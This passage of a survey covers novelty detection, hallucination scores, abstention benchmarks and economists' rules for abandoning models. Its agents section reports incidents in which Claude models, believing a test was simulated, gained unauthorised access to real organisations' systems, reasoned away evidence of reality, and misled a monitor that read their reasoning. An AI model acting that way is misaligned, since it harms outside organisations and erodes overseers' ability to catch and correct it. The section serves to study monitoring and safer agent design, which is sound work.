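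Comparing each candidate for the unfamiliar bank with a frozen reserve of familiar examples, and never with the bank itself, keeps earlier mistakes from making new ones more likely. At Balachandran's settings, an input can enter the bank only if its conformal p-value is about 0.006 or lower. In the main experiments, wrong entries never made up more than about 11% of the bank.

This makes updating safe but not useful, because at the same false-alarm limit, the detector with the protected bank typically caught 11 percentage points fewer novel inputs than the original score alone. An operator could avoid the poisoning just as well by not updating the bank. The reserve must also resemble current familiar inputs. Balachandran took it from the test data, but an operator would have to collect and check new examples.

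Leaving everything frozen can let false alarms rise above the intended rate. A threshold set on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate produced 19% on the test data. Balachandran's second procedure resets the threshold using the unlabelled stream. Where drift was substantial, it brought false alarms down to about 4% and typically caught two-thirds as many novel inputs as a threshold set with labels.

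Some of that loss is unavoidable because the unlabelled stream can be identical whether familiar inputs have become more unusual or novel inputs have arrived that look just like unusual familiar ones. If 5% of inputs are novel and the false-alarm rate must stay below 10% even under drift, no method without labels can guarantee catching more than 69% of the novel inputs.

### Learning new categories

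A new skin disease calls for a new label, which none of these updates provides. *OpenGCD* (2023) divides the task, called open-world recognition, into three steps:

1. Classify inputs from known categories and reject the rest.
2. Group the rejected inputs and label the groups as new categories.
3. Train the classifier on the new categories without letting it forget the old ones.

Category discovery, the grouping part of the second step, uses the known categories to learn what makes two inputs alike. *Unseen Class Discovery in Open-world Classification* (2018) trains a network on known categories to predict whether two images belong to the same one. A clustering algorithm then uses these predictions to group the rejected images and estimate how many new categories they contain.

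The approach works best when new categories differ from each other in the same ways the old ones do. *Open-world machine learning* (2024) notes that the similarity between old and new categories determines how much knowledge carries over. But a new category can be too similar to an old one. The network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, so clustering those features would probably mix the two.

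*Learn to Categorize or Categorize to Learn?* (2023) points out that early methods assumed every input to be grouped came from a new category. That is a poor assumption when novelty is rare. In the earlier example, only 40 of the 5,035 alarms came from novel inputs, and such a method would assign the other 4,995 to new categories as well. Generalized category discovery allows a mix of known and new categories, so it can return falsely rejected inputs to the known categories they belong to.

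People label the known categories at the start of this process, and later they have to name the new groups. A dermatologist might find that one group shows a rare disease, another an unusual form of a common one, and a third only smudges on the lens. Clustering saves work because looking at a few photographs may be enough to name a group of 50. It helps little with conditions in the skin collection that had only one patient.

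*Category Discovery* (2025) also describes methods that choose names for new categories from an open vocabulary. Such a method could suggest a name to the dermatologist, but someone would still have to check the name before the classifier used it in diagnosis.

### Repairing a model of the world

An agent also needs to predict what its actions will do, and new categories don't help if the rules of its environment have changed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded work on this problem through its SAIL-ON programme from 2019 to 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten teams built agents while six others designed the tests and kept the changes secret. Each trial began with ordinary games and introduced a change at a point unknown to the agent. In chess, for example, captured pieces might return to the board after a delay. The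 evaluators measured how soon the agent detected the change and how well it played afterwards, compared with an agent that couldn't adapt.

One of the resulting designs is HYDRA, which Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) present in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*. One of its test domains was Science Birds, a version of the game Angry Birds in which the player launches birds at pigs. HYDRA plans with an explicit model of the game, including gravity and the damage that birds do to blocks. It works as follows:

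1. Make a plan and use the model to simulate what should happen.
2. Carry out the plan and record what does happen.
3. Compute an inconsistency score from the differences.
4. If the score exceeds a threshold, search for changes to the model that make its predictions match the observations.
5. Make a new plan with the repaired model.

The general form of the score is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ γⁱ × (distance between observed state i and predicted state i),

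where n is the number of states and γ is between 0 and 1. The factor γⁱ gives later states less weight, because small errors build up over time. For Science Birds, the score adds 50 for a wrong prediction about which pigs die to the difference between the predicted and observed peak height of the bird. The threshold is 10.

Suppose the model expects a bird launched straight up at a speed of 20 to reach a height of 20.4 under gravity of 9.8. If the bird reaches 40.8, the score is the difference, 20.4, and the agent starts searching for a repair. Halving gravity would explain the height, but so would raising the launch speed to 28.3. The first repair predicts that the bird takes 4.1 seconds to reach its peak and the second predicts 2.9, so the agent can choose between them only if it compares timing as well as height.

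Mohan and colleagues also tested HYDRA on balancing a pole on a moving cart and on crafting a pogo stick in Minecraft. They report that it adapted to certain types of change after few interactions, and that people can understand its repairs, which are changes to named parts of the model. However, the designers set the thresholds by hand, and the search can repair only what the model can represent. For example, if wind appeared in a game whose model had no wind, HYDRA might settle on a false value for gravity.

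Holder and colleagues report that adaptation across the programme did not depend directly on accurate detection. Some agents kept playing well because their strategy didn't rely on whatever had changed, and identifying the type of change didn't significantly help agents adapt. People remained better than the agents at Angry Birds with altered physics. That comparison used *NovPhy* (2023), a test bed with 40 scenarios that each introduce a change. The researchers told its seven learning agents when a change occurred, so those agents didn't even have to detect it.

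Newer agents built on language models benefit more from knowing what has changed. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks to complete by typing computer commands. They then changed one condition that a successful solution had relied on, such as by making a folder read-only, while keeping the task solvable. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84% to 53%.

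In about 80% of runs, two of the models, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20, recognised that something had changed. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the change in 79% of runs and revised its strategy in 78%, compared with 55% and 47% for Grok-4.20. On the altered tasks, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 75% and Grok-4.20 had one of 36%. Part of that gap reflects general ability, since GPT-5.5 also did better on the original tasks.

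Singh and colleagues therefore also ran the altered tasks with instructions that stated the exact change. The models regained 72% of their lost success on average, so they still did not always find a way around the fault. This result differs from the SAIL-ON result, perhaps because the instructions stated the specific fault, such as the read-only folder, while the SAIL-ON agents identified only a broad type of change.

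## Applying the checks to language models and agents

A language model also ends in a softmax, but its categories are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The scores used for image classifiers could therefore apply to each choice of token, but deciding what they should detect is much harder.

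A dog is clearly new to a network that has seen only airplanes, cats and trucks. It is harder to tell whether a question about an obscure village is new to a large language model, because the training data cover most of the public web and outsiders often can't inspect them. The language model also can't lack a label for the answer, as the network lacked "dog", because its tokens can spell out almost any answer. Familiarity with a question is also a weaker sign that the answer will be right. TruthfulQA, a standard test, asks about subjects on which false beliefs are common. The web repeats those beliefs, so a model can give a false answer to a question it has seen many times.

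Researchers can be fairly sure that a concept is outside a model's training data if they invented it themselves. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about invented concepts, and reports that how models respond to these is a reliable guide to how they respond to rare real ones.

### Drawing a boundary around ordinary text

The boundary is clearer when a model has one narrow task. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) studies a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. When such a model receives CNN articles, a common failure is to output "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary.

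An earlier detector averages the feature vectors of all the tokens in an article and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the average, which can hide what is unusual. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, with features (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds average (0, 0), so the detector can't tell them apart. AP-OOD uses a weighted average instead:

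1. Learn a direction w from familiar texts, and compute w · z for the features z of each token.
2. Apply softmax to β(w · z), where β is a positive constant, to get a weight for each token. Tokens that point strongly along w count most.
3. Take the weighted average of w · z, and subtract the same quantity computed over all the training texts together.
4. Square the difference, and add up the results for several directions. A high total means that the text is unfamiliar.

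With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar tokens have values of 2 and −2 and weights of 98% and 2%, so their weighted average is 1.93. The training texts together also average 1.93, so a familiar text scores zero. Both unfamiliar tokens have a value of 0, so an unfamiliar text scores 1.93², or 3.7.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the BBC summariser on four kinds of unfamiliar text. AP-OOD had an average FPR95 of 4.7%, compared with 27.8% for the next best method and 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance. The hardest set was news from CNN and the Daily Mail, with an FPR95 of 12.9% for AP-OOD and 92.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. On English-to-French translation, AP-OOD only reduced FPR95 from 77.1% to 70.4%, so most unfamiliar texts still passed.

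They also tried perplexity, which is e raised to the average of −log p over the tokens the model wrote. Low perplexity means the model assigned high probability to those tokens. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance.

Someone has to choose what counts as ordinary input for a general assistant. In *Trust the Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) collected about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public sources and built a detector that flags departures from them. Three existing networks each turn a prompt into a vector. The detector measures how that vector is positioned among its nearest neighbours in each network's space, and compares these measurements with those for harmless prompts. Its training uses no harmful examples.

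With the threshold set to catch 95% of the offensive messages in OffensEval, a collection of tweets, the detector wrongly flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best alternative. But the harmless prompts were mostly instructions to an assistant, so the detector may have been responding partly to the difference between tweets and instructions, much as an image detector can respond to a change of camera.

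### Disagreement between answers

A user often cares less about whether a question is unusual than about whether the answer is a hallucination, which is a fluent but false statement. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, looks for hallucinations by asking the same question repeatedly:

1. Have the model answer several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
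2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares, and flag the answer if it is high.

Suppose four answers to a question about Australia's capital all name Canberra in different words. Counting each wording separately would give an entropy of two bits, but all four have the same meaning and form one group, so the semantic entropy is zero. If two answers name Canberra, one Sydney and one Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits.

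Sampling several answers to a question and measuring their entropy resembles using an ensemble, except that all the answers come from one network. If the network has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may answer "Sydney" every time, and the entropy will be zero. Each extra answer also takes as long to generate as the first.

Semantic entropy works best on short answers. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) argues that multi-step reasoning problems are harder because correct solutions can take many different routes and are difficult to compare.

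### Treating each token as a classification

Liu and colleagues instead score a single answer as the model writes it. They adapt two OOD scores to the model's last layer, which has one list of weights per token. NCI measures how closely the features align with the top token's weights. fDBD measures how far the features would have to move for another token to become the top one.

If f_a and f_c are the logits of the top token a and an alternative c, and w_a and w_c are their weights, that distance is approximately

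D = (f_a − f_c) / ‖w_a − w_c‖.

If "Canberra" leads "Sydney" by 3 and their weights are 1.5 apart, the features would have to move 2 units. The full procedure is:

1. At each step, compute D for the k most likely alternatives and take the average.
2. Divide by the distance from the features to the mean of the training features.
3. Average over all the tokens in the answer, and flag the answer if the result is low.

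The mean in step 2 would normally come from the training data, which are unavailable or too large to process. Liu and colleagues instead use the point at which the logits vary least across the vocabulary, which is zero for one of their models. In a test with NCI, this point gave an AUROC of 0.66, while a mean measured on sample questions gave 0.63.

The number of alternatives made little difference. On one dataset, the AUROC was 0.686 with one alternative, 0.692 with 1,000 and 0.682 with the whole vocabulary. The calculation added about 2% to the time per token.

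The table gives AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones. CSQA tests common sense, and GSM8K and AQuA test mathematics. Llama and Qwen are small open models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

| Score | Llama: CSQA | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: AQuA | Qwen: CSQA | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, three answers | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
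| Perplexity | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| NCI | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| fDBD | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The adapted scores did best but still ranked between a fifth and a third of the pairs in the wrong order. Semantic entropy was somewhat disadvantaged by having only three answers per question. Liu and colleagues add that their scores may not outperform the others on TriviaQA, a quiz dataset where answers are often only a few tokens long. All of these scores detect uncertainty, so they will miss mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

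### How often models decline to answer

A language model can also flag a problem itself by answering "I don't know" or asking for missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that nobody could properly answer. Some questions had no known answer, rested on a false premise, depended on personal opinion or asked about events after the model's training. In others, the context or the user's intention was unclear. For example, a dog owner might ask how much of a drug to give at 5 milligrams per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight.

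They created some of these questions by deleting the background information from ordinary mathematics and science problems, and kept the originals so that a model couldn't do well by declining everything. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A smaller language model judged whether each response was an abstention, with 88% accuracy on a sample that people had labelled.

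Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of famous unknowns to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered, since the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 had about the same average recall.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were trained from, and found that the extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training improved accuracy. The models often invented missing information instead of abstaining. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 tokens to as many as 4,096 improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

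The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but don't report it in their answers. Part of the failure therefore seems to be in reporting uncertainty rather than detecting it. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention without causing many unnecessary refusals, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

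The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have similar trouble. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in one that didn't name the person or thing it was about. For instance, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became one about which tribe "this chief" led.

The models asked for clarification or declined on only 34% of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, they were wrong on 39% of the complete versions and 52% of the incomplete ones. They mentioned the missing information or stated their assumptions in just 6% of their answers to incomplete questions. Three-quarters of all wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might", and hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

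The test conditions may have discouraged the models from asking questions. Sadi and colleagues told them to answer "accurately and concisely" and used the lowest available reasoning settings. Some of the incomplete questions still contained enough clues to suggest an answer.

### Why training can reward a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives no credit for blank answers. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions and would guess four of the other 40 correctly. It scores 64 if it guesses and 60 if it answers "I don't know" to those 40. Developers who select the version with the higher score will therefore select the one that guesses.

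Deducting one point for each wrong answer would change the scores to 28 for guessing and 60 for abstaining. By Chow's rule, if a wrong answer loses c points, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). With a nine-point penalty, that threshold is 90%.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the best-known benchmarks are scored, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while leaderboards still reward guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight prominent benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, that grade answers only as right or wrong. It adds that human raters often prefer confident answers, so models trained on their ratings learn to sound confident.

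Some of the results in *AbstentionBench* fit this argument. Kirichenko and colleagues compared models saved at successive stages of training. Learning from example answers and human preferences mostly increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage rewarded answers that a program could check, and abstention fell.

That doesn't show the scoring rule was responsible. If nearly all the training problems had answers, the model may have learned to expect one. Changing the penalty for errors would not correct that expectation unless developers also added unanswerable problems.

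More recent work tries to directly train models to abstain. The model in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) learns to write "I don't know" in a fixed format that a program can recognise. The result stated in the title of *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that reasoning and abstention need not conflict.

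### Agents that misjudge their situation

A model that acts over many hours can be wrong about its whole situation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online.

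Anthropic concluded in its first report, on July 30, that the models had apparently believed the systems were part of the simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, encountered many signs that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed each one separately to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of them as evidence of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of the model's steps clearly stated that the system was real. Another 72% described the observations as part of the simulation, and the rest did not address the question. At one point the model wrote that a page "smells like the REAL internet", but in the next step it concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

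An internal research model examined the question much more carefully but concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. During that investigation, it read 31% of the evidence as real, compared with 66% for a fresh copy of the model. A perfect replica would produce the same observations as the real internet, so a model that accepts this explanation can dismiss almost any evidence against it.

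Some difference between the original run and the fresh copies is reasonable, because the original model had instructions that described a simulation. However, Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to a harmful plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share later fell nearly to zero, even though the model kept seeing signs that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

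Anthropic suspects that training contributed. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that is unsure may have learned to assume it is in one. Such a model would resemble a classifier that expects melanoma to be as rare as it was in its training data.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake by assuming that a company it had reached, and correctly recognised as real, was part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the decision with more evidence that the company was real, the model behaved much as before. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model engaged with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a stronger instruction reduced it to zero.

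### What a detector would have had to watch

The warning sign was that the model's observations contradicted the claims in its instructions. An OOD score for single inputs would probably have missed this, because an ordinary web page is in distribution for a model trained on the web.

The model's own reasoning was a poor guide to that conflict. Anthropic ran an existing monitor, also a language model, on the records of the incidents. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, actions and results. Reading the reasoning had convinced the monitor that everything was simulated. With the internal research model, the reasoning was useful, because the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not eventually noticed the harm and described it. A safer monitor might therefore check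 the records both with and without the reasoning, and raise an alarm if either check finds a problem.

The comparison with fresh copies could also serve as a detector. The operator would show each new observation to a fresh copy of the model and raise an alarm if the copy judged far more of them to be real than the agent did. The operator would have to set the threshold using runs in genuine simulations, because a good simulation would also look real to a fresh copy. The copy would share any blind spots from the agent's training, so a different model might be a better judge.

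Reading the model's internal state gave weaker evidence. Mythos 5 called its environment simulated at 234 steps. At 19% of those steps, an interpretability tool produced descriptions suggesting that the model internally represented the environment as real. Anthropic warns that the tool can produce false descriptions and treats the result as inconclusive.

Correcting the belief also would not always have been enough. When Anthropic added evidence of reality just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. A single line stating outright that the system was on the public internet, however, stopped the original plan. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40%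 when it came three turns earlier. An automatic halt would not depend on how the model responded to such messages.

Training can reduce the problem. Anthropic continued training an earlier version of Mythos 5 on a wider set of tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. This version averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake, so the results may not show how they would behave in a real system.

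Agents also need a way to stop. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Bonagiri and colleagues that telling agents to quit when uncertain makes them substantially safer with little loss of helpfulness. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with permission to end the task if the environment had failed. The model always quit within four turns of finding that its assigned target had gone offline. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its task had become impossible and tried eight times to abandon it, but the test's configuration kept it running.

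## Economists' rules for when an agent drops its model

Bayesian updating can't reject a whole set of hypotheses, so economists have proposed other rules for dropping a model. Some are meant to describe how investors, patients and central banks behave, and others to find out when such behaviour works well. Each rule has a trigger, the condition under which the agent gives up its current model, and most also specify how the agent picks the next one.

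### Unexpected news

Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012) starts from two weaknesses of Bayes' rule. The rule divides by the probability of the news, so it gives no answer if that probability was zero. In experiments, people also often depart from the rule and tend to overreact to news they had thought very unlikely.

Ortoleva's agent has several candidate models, each of which gives a probability to everything that might happen. It also has a prior over priors, ρ, which records how plausible each model is. The agent proceeds as follows:

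1. Adopt the model π with the highest ρ, and ignore the others.
2. When news A arrives, check π(A), the probability that the model gave to A.
3. If π(A) is above a threshold ε, keep the model and update it by Bayes' rule.
4. If π(A) is ε or less, return to ρ and multiply each model's plausibility by the probability it gave to A. Adopt the model with the highest result, and update it on A.

Suppose an investor assigns 80% plausibility to a "calm" model, in which the market has a 1% chance of crashing each year, and 20% to a "fragile" model, in which the chance is 20%. The threshold is 5%, and the investor starts with the calm model. If the market crashes, the calm model's 1% is below the threshold, so the investor compares 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 with 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and adopts the fragile model. The investor's estimated chance of a crash the next year rises from 1% to 20%. A Bayesian who averaged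 the two models would move from 4.8% to 16.8%, a smaller jump.

The trigger doesn't always lead to a new model. If the fragile model had been only 4% plausible, the investor would have chosen the calm one again, by 0.0096 to 0.008. The investor can also keep a model that scores lower than the alternative. Suppose the news is a mild slump, with a probability of 10% under the calm model and 60% under the fragile one. The products are 0.08 for the calm model and 0.12 for the fragile one, but the investor never computes them because 10% is above the threshold.

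Ortoleva defends using only one model at a time, which may seem irrational, by arguing that estimating many models takes a lot of effort and that people who consider complex theories may overfit their data. Ortoleva also derives the rule from axioms about choice, including a new one, Dynamic Coherence, which rules out circular reactions. If learning A makes the agent certain of B, learning B makes it certain of C, and learning C makes it certain of A, then the agent must have the same preferences after learning A as after learning C.

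Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, objects that this axiom permits almost anything. It has no effect when the agent thinks every outcome consistent with the news is possible, and an economist can then choose ρ to fit any reaction. The threshold may also be arbitrarily close to 1. So the four steps are precise, but the axioms restrict the agent's behavior very little.

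Weinstein also warns against applying a threshold to each piece of news separately. If a coin is fair, any exact sequence of ten flips has a probability of 1 in 1,024. An agent that counts the whole sequence as one piece of news and uses a 5% threshold will therefore reject the fair-coin model whatever sequence it sees. The rule must instead keep the total probability of rejecting a true model small.

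### What inconsistency costs

Weinstein nevertheless defends agents who occasionally break Bayes' rule. If a learner allows for every possible bias of a coin and then sees heads and tails alternate 100 times, updating will make the learner nearly certain that the coin is fair and its flips independent, although anyone would suspect a trick. The learner could have included alternation among the hypotheses, but there are too many possible patterns to list them all. Weinstein compares requiring a complete list to making a chess player decide on a complete strategy before the game.

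The usual argument against breaking Bayes' rule is that a clever bookmaker can exploit it with a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The investor with the calm and fragile models is open to one:

1. Before the first year, the bookmaker pays the investor $1 for insurance that pays $100 if a second crash follows a first. The deal is off if the first crash doesn't happen. At a probability of 1%, this is a fair price.
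2. If the first crash happens, the investor adopts the fragile model and will pay $20 for the same insurance. The two policies cancel, which leaves a loss of $19.
3. To make the loss certain, the bookmaker also offers a bet at the start that pays the investor $18.81 if the first crash happens and costs 19 cents if it doesn't. This too is fair at 1%.

The investor loses 19 cents whatever happens. Weinstein proved that such a loss can never exceed

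(probability of ever dropping the initial model) × (most the agent can lose on bets made afterwards),

where the probability comes from the initial model itself. Here the limit is 1% of $20, or 20 cents. In Weinstein's example, an agent with a 5% chance of changing models who never risks more than $100 afterwards can lose at most $5 for certain.

The proof uses the initial model's probabilities, under which every bet the agent accepts before a switch at least breaks even on average. Only later bets can lose on average, and the agent rarely gets to make them. A guaranteed loss can't be larger than the average loss.

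To use this result, an agent must know that its total chance of switching is small, even though it can't list in advance every pattern that would make it switch. Weinstein suggests setting a budget for that chance. An agent that notices six alternating flips might decide to drop the fair-coin model if the next ten also alternate. Under the model, that has a probability of about 0.1%, which the agent subtracts from a total budget of, say, 5%. The test doesn't count if the agent chooses it after seeing all 16 flips. The result limits only the loss from inconsistency, and the new model may still be worse than the old one.

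### Testing beliefs about an opponent

Learning is harder when the thing to be learned is another learner. As one player adapts, the other player's model of the first goes out of date. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, describes a theorem that perfectly rational players who know too little about each other's payoffs may never learn to predict each other. Foster and Young (2003), in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, avoid this result by letting players choose actions that are only nearly the best. In the simplest version for two players, each does the following:

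1. Choose at random a hypothesis p about how often the opponent uses each action.
2. Play a smoothed best response to p, which mostly uses the best action but sometimes uses others.
3. In each period, start a test with probability 1/s.
4. During a test, record the opponent's actual frequencies p′ over the next s periods. If the distance between p′ and p exceeds a tolerance τ, return to step 1. Otherwise, keep the hypothesis.

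Suppose a goalkeeper believes a striker shoots left half the time, and tests this over 100 penalties with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. The goalkeeper keeps the hypothesis if 55 shots go left and drops it if 65 do.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and in an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by doing so. Foster and Young proved that for any finite game and any ε above zero, players who use a large enough s and a small enough τ will be in an ε-equilibrium at least 1 − ε of the time. If they increase s and reduce τ slowly enough, the probability that their play is close to a Nash equilibrium tends to 1. They don't need to know anything about each other's payoffs.

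Young calls the random choice in step 1 crucial, even though it ignores what a rejected hypothesis could suggest about a better one. Players far from equilibrium soon fail a test and draw again. Once they happen to land near an equilibrium, they rarely fail, so they stay there for a long time. But landing near one can take very long. If each of two players has two actions and must guess a frequency to within five percentage points, both will guess well on the same draw only about once in 100 attempts, and more actions make this much rarer.

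Players' beliefs can also pass the test when the players haven't found a good equilibrium. In a recent variant, *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Yang and Wu, 2025), players can replace a belief even after it passes its test, and are more likely to do so when their payoffs are low. This favours some equilibria over others.

### A central bank that tests its model

Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, apply a similar idea to a central bank whose decisions change the data it learns from. The bank suspects that all its models are wrong. It uses one model at a time, updates the coefficients as data arrive, and tests it every period.

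The test monitors how far the coefficients have to move. If Q_n is the size of the latest adjustment compared with its usual variation, the bank keeps a running average

T_n = T_{n−1} + g(Q_n − T_{n−1}),

where g is a small positive weight. It rejects the model when T_n exceeds a threshold. Averaging prevents a single odd period from causing a rejection. The threshold starts high, because a newly adopted model needs time to settle, and then falls.

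After a rejection, the bank picks a model with probability proportional to exp(−φω), where ω is the variance of the model's past forecast errors and φ controls how strongly accuracy counts. If φ = 2 and two models have variances of 1 and 1.5, the bank has a 73% chance of picking the more accurate one. It may pick the rejected model again.

Cho and Kasa tried this in a simulation that the economist Thomas Sargent had designed. The bank dislikes both inflation π and unemployment u, and wants u² + π² to be as low as possible on average. It fits a straight line, u = γ₀ + γ₁π, to past data. This line is a Phillips curve, which shows a trade-off between the two. In truth, inflation lowers unemployment only when it takes the public by surprise:

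u = u* − b(π − x) + noise,

where x is the inflation that the bank aims for and the public expects, and u* is the natural rate of unemployment.

Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 5% and each point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point. If the bank aims for 5% inflation, the data scatter along the line u = 10 − π. Zero inflation would leave unemployment at 5%, but a bank that trusts this line predicts 10% and concludes that 5% inflation is the best target. That policy then produces data that fit the bank's belief, which economists call a self-confirming equilibrium.

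Occasionally a run of shocks makes the trade-off look weaker. The bank then lowers its target, finds that unemployment doesn't rise, and lowers the target again until inflation is close to zero. But small inflation surprises still move unemployment, so the trade-off gradually reappears in the estimates and the bank drifts back to 5%. Cho and Kasa put four versions of the bank through the same shocks:

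- **One model.** The cycle repeats indefinitely.
- **One model and a t-test.** The bank aims for zero inflation unless the data reject the hypothesis that γ₁ = 0. Surprise inflation and unemployment really are correlated, so the data soon reject it, and the cycle hardly changes.
- **Bayesian averaging.** The bank adds a second model in which inflation has no effect on unemployment, gives each model a probability of 50%, and averages their recommended targets. It favours the no-effect model for a while, but ends up convinced of the trade-off.
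- **Testing and switching.** The bank has the same two models but uses one at a time. When inflation first falls sharply, the coefficients move so fast that the bank rejects the trade-off model. It switches to the no-effect model, and inflation stays near zero.

Averaging fails because both models are wrong. The no-effect model leaves out the real influence of surprises, so the trade-off model forecasts better, even though it leads to worse policy. Cho and Kasa acknowledge that Bayesian averaging did identify the correct model in an earlier study by Cogley and others, but the bank in that study had the correct model among its options and knew each model's coefficients in advance.

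The test doesn't identify the true model either. Any model in use can adapt to the data it helps to produce, so only rare runs of shocks cause a rejection. Cho and Kasa say these rejections are in a sense false alarms. The expected time before one grows roughly like exp(S/ε), where ε is the rate at which the bank updates its coefficients and S measures how hard it is for shocks to push the model out of its equilibrium. If S is 0.05 for one model and 0.10 for another, the second lasts about 150 times as long when ε is 0.01, and about 22,000 times as long when ε is 0.005.

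If the bank updates slowly enough, it therefore uses the most durable model almost all the time. In this simulation, that model also gave the best policy. Cho and Kasa give another example, in which the bank is unsure whether to interpret its data in a Keynesian or a classical way and ends up using the wrong model most of the time.

### Waiting for a better rival

A bank that follows this procedure can reject its model without having a better one. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that gives up a model only for a rival that explains the data better. The agent monitors the Bayes factor,

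(probability of all the data so far under the rival) / (probability of the same data under the current model).

If a model has unknown settings, the agent averages the probability over them, using the weights it gave them at the start. It switches to the rival when the Bayes factor exceeds a threshold α, which is greater than 1 because changing models takes effort. With several rivals, it picks the one with the highest Bayes factor. Suppose α is 10 and the agent switches when the factor reaches 12. The old model's Bayes factor against the new one is then 1/12, and that factor must grow more than 120-fold before the agent switches back.

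Even with unlimited data, an agent can keep a wrong model after this comparison if its own actions prevent contrary data from appearing. Suppose a safe asset pays 3% and a risky one pays 5% on average, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. In an optimist's model, the risky asset's average return is 8%, and in a pessimist's model it is 2%. Both are wrong by three points, while a rival model has the correct figure of 5%.

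The optimist invests in the risky asset. Each return raises the logarithm of the rival's Bayes factor by 3²/(2 × 5²) = 0.18 on average, so the factor reaches 10 after about 13 periods and the optimist changes models. The pessimist buys the safe asset, which pays 3% as every model predicts, so the Bayes factor stays at 1 and the pessimist never changes models.

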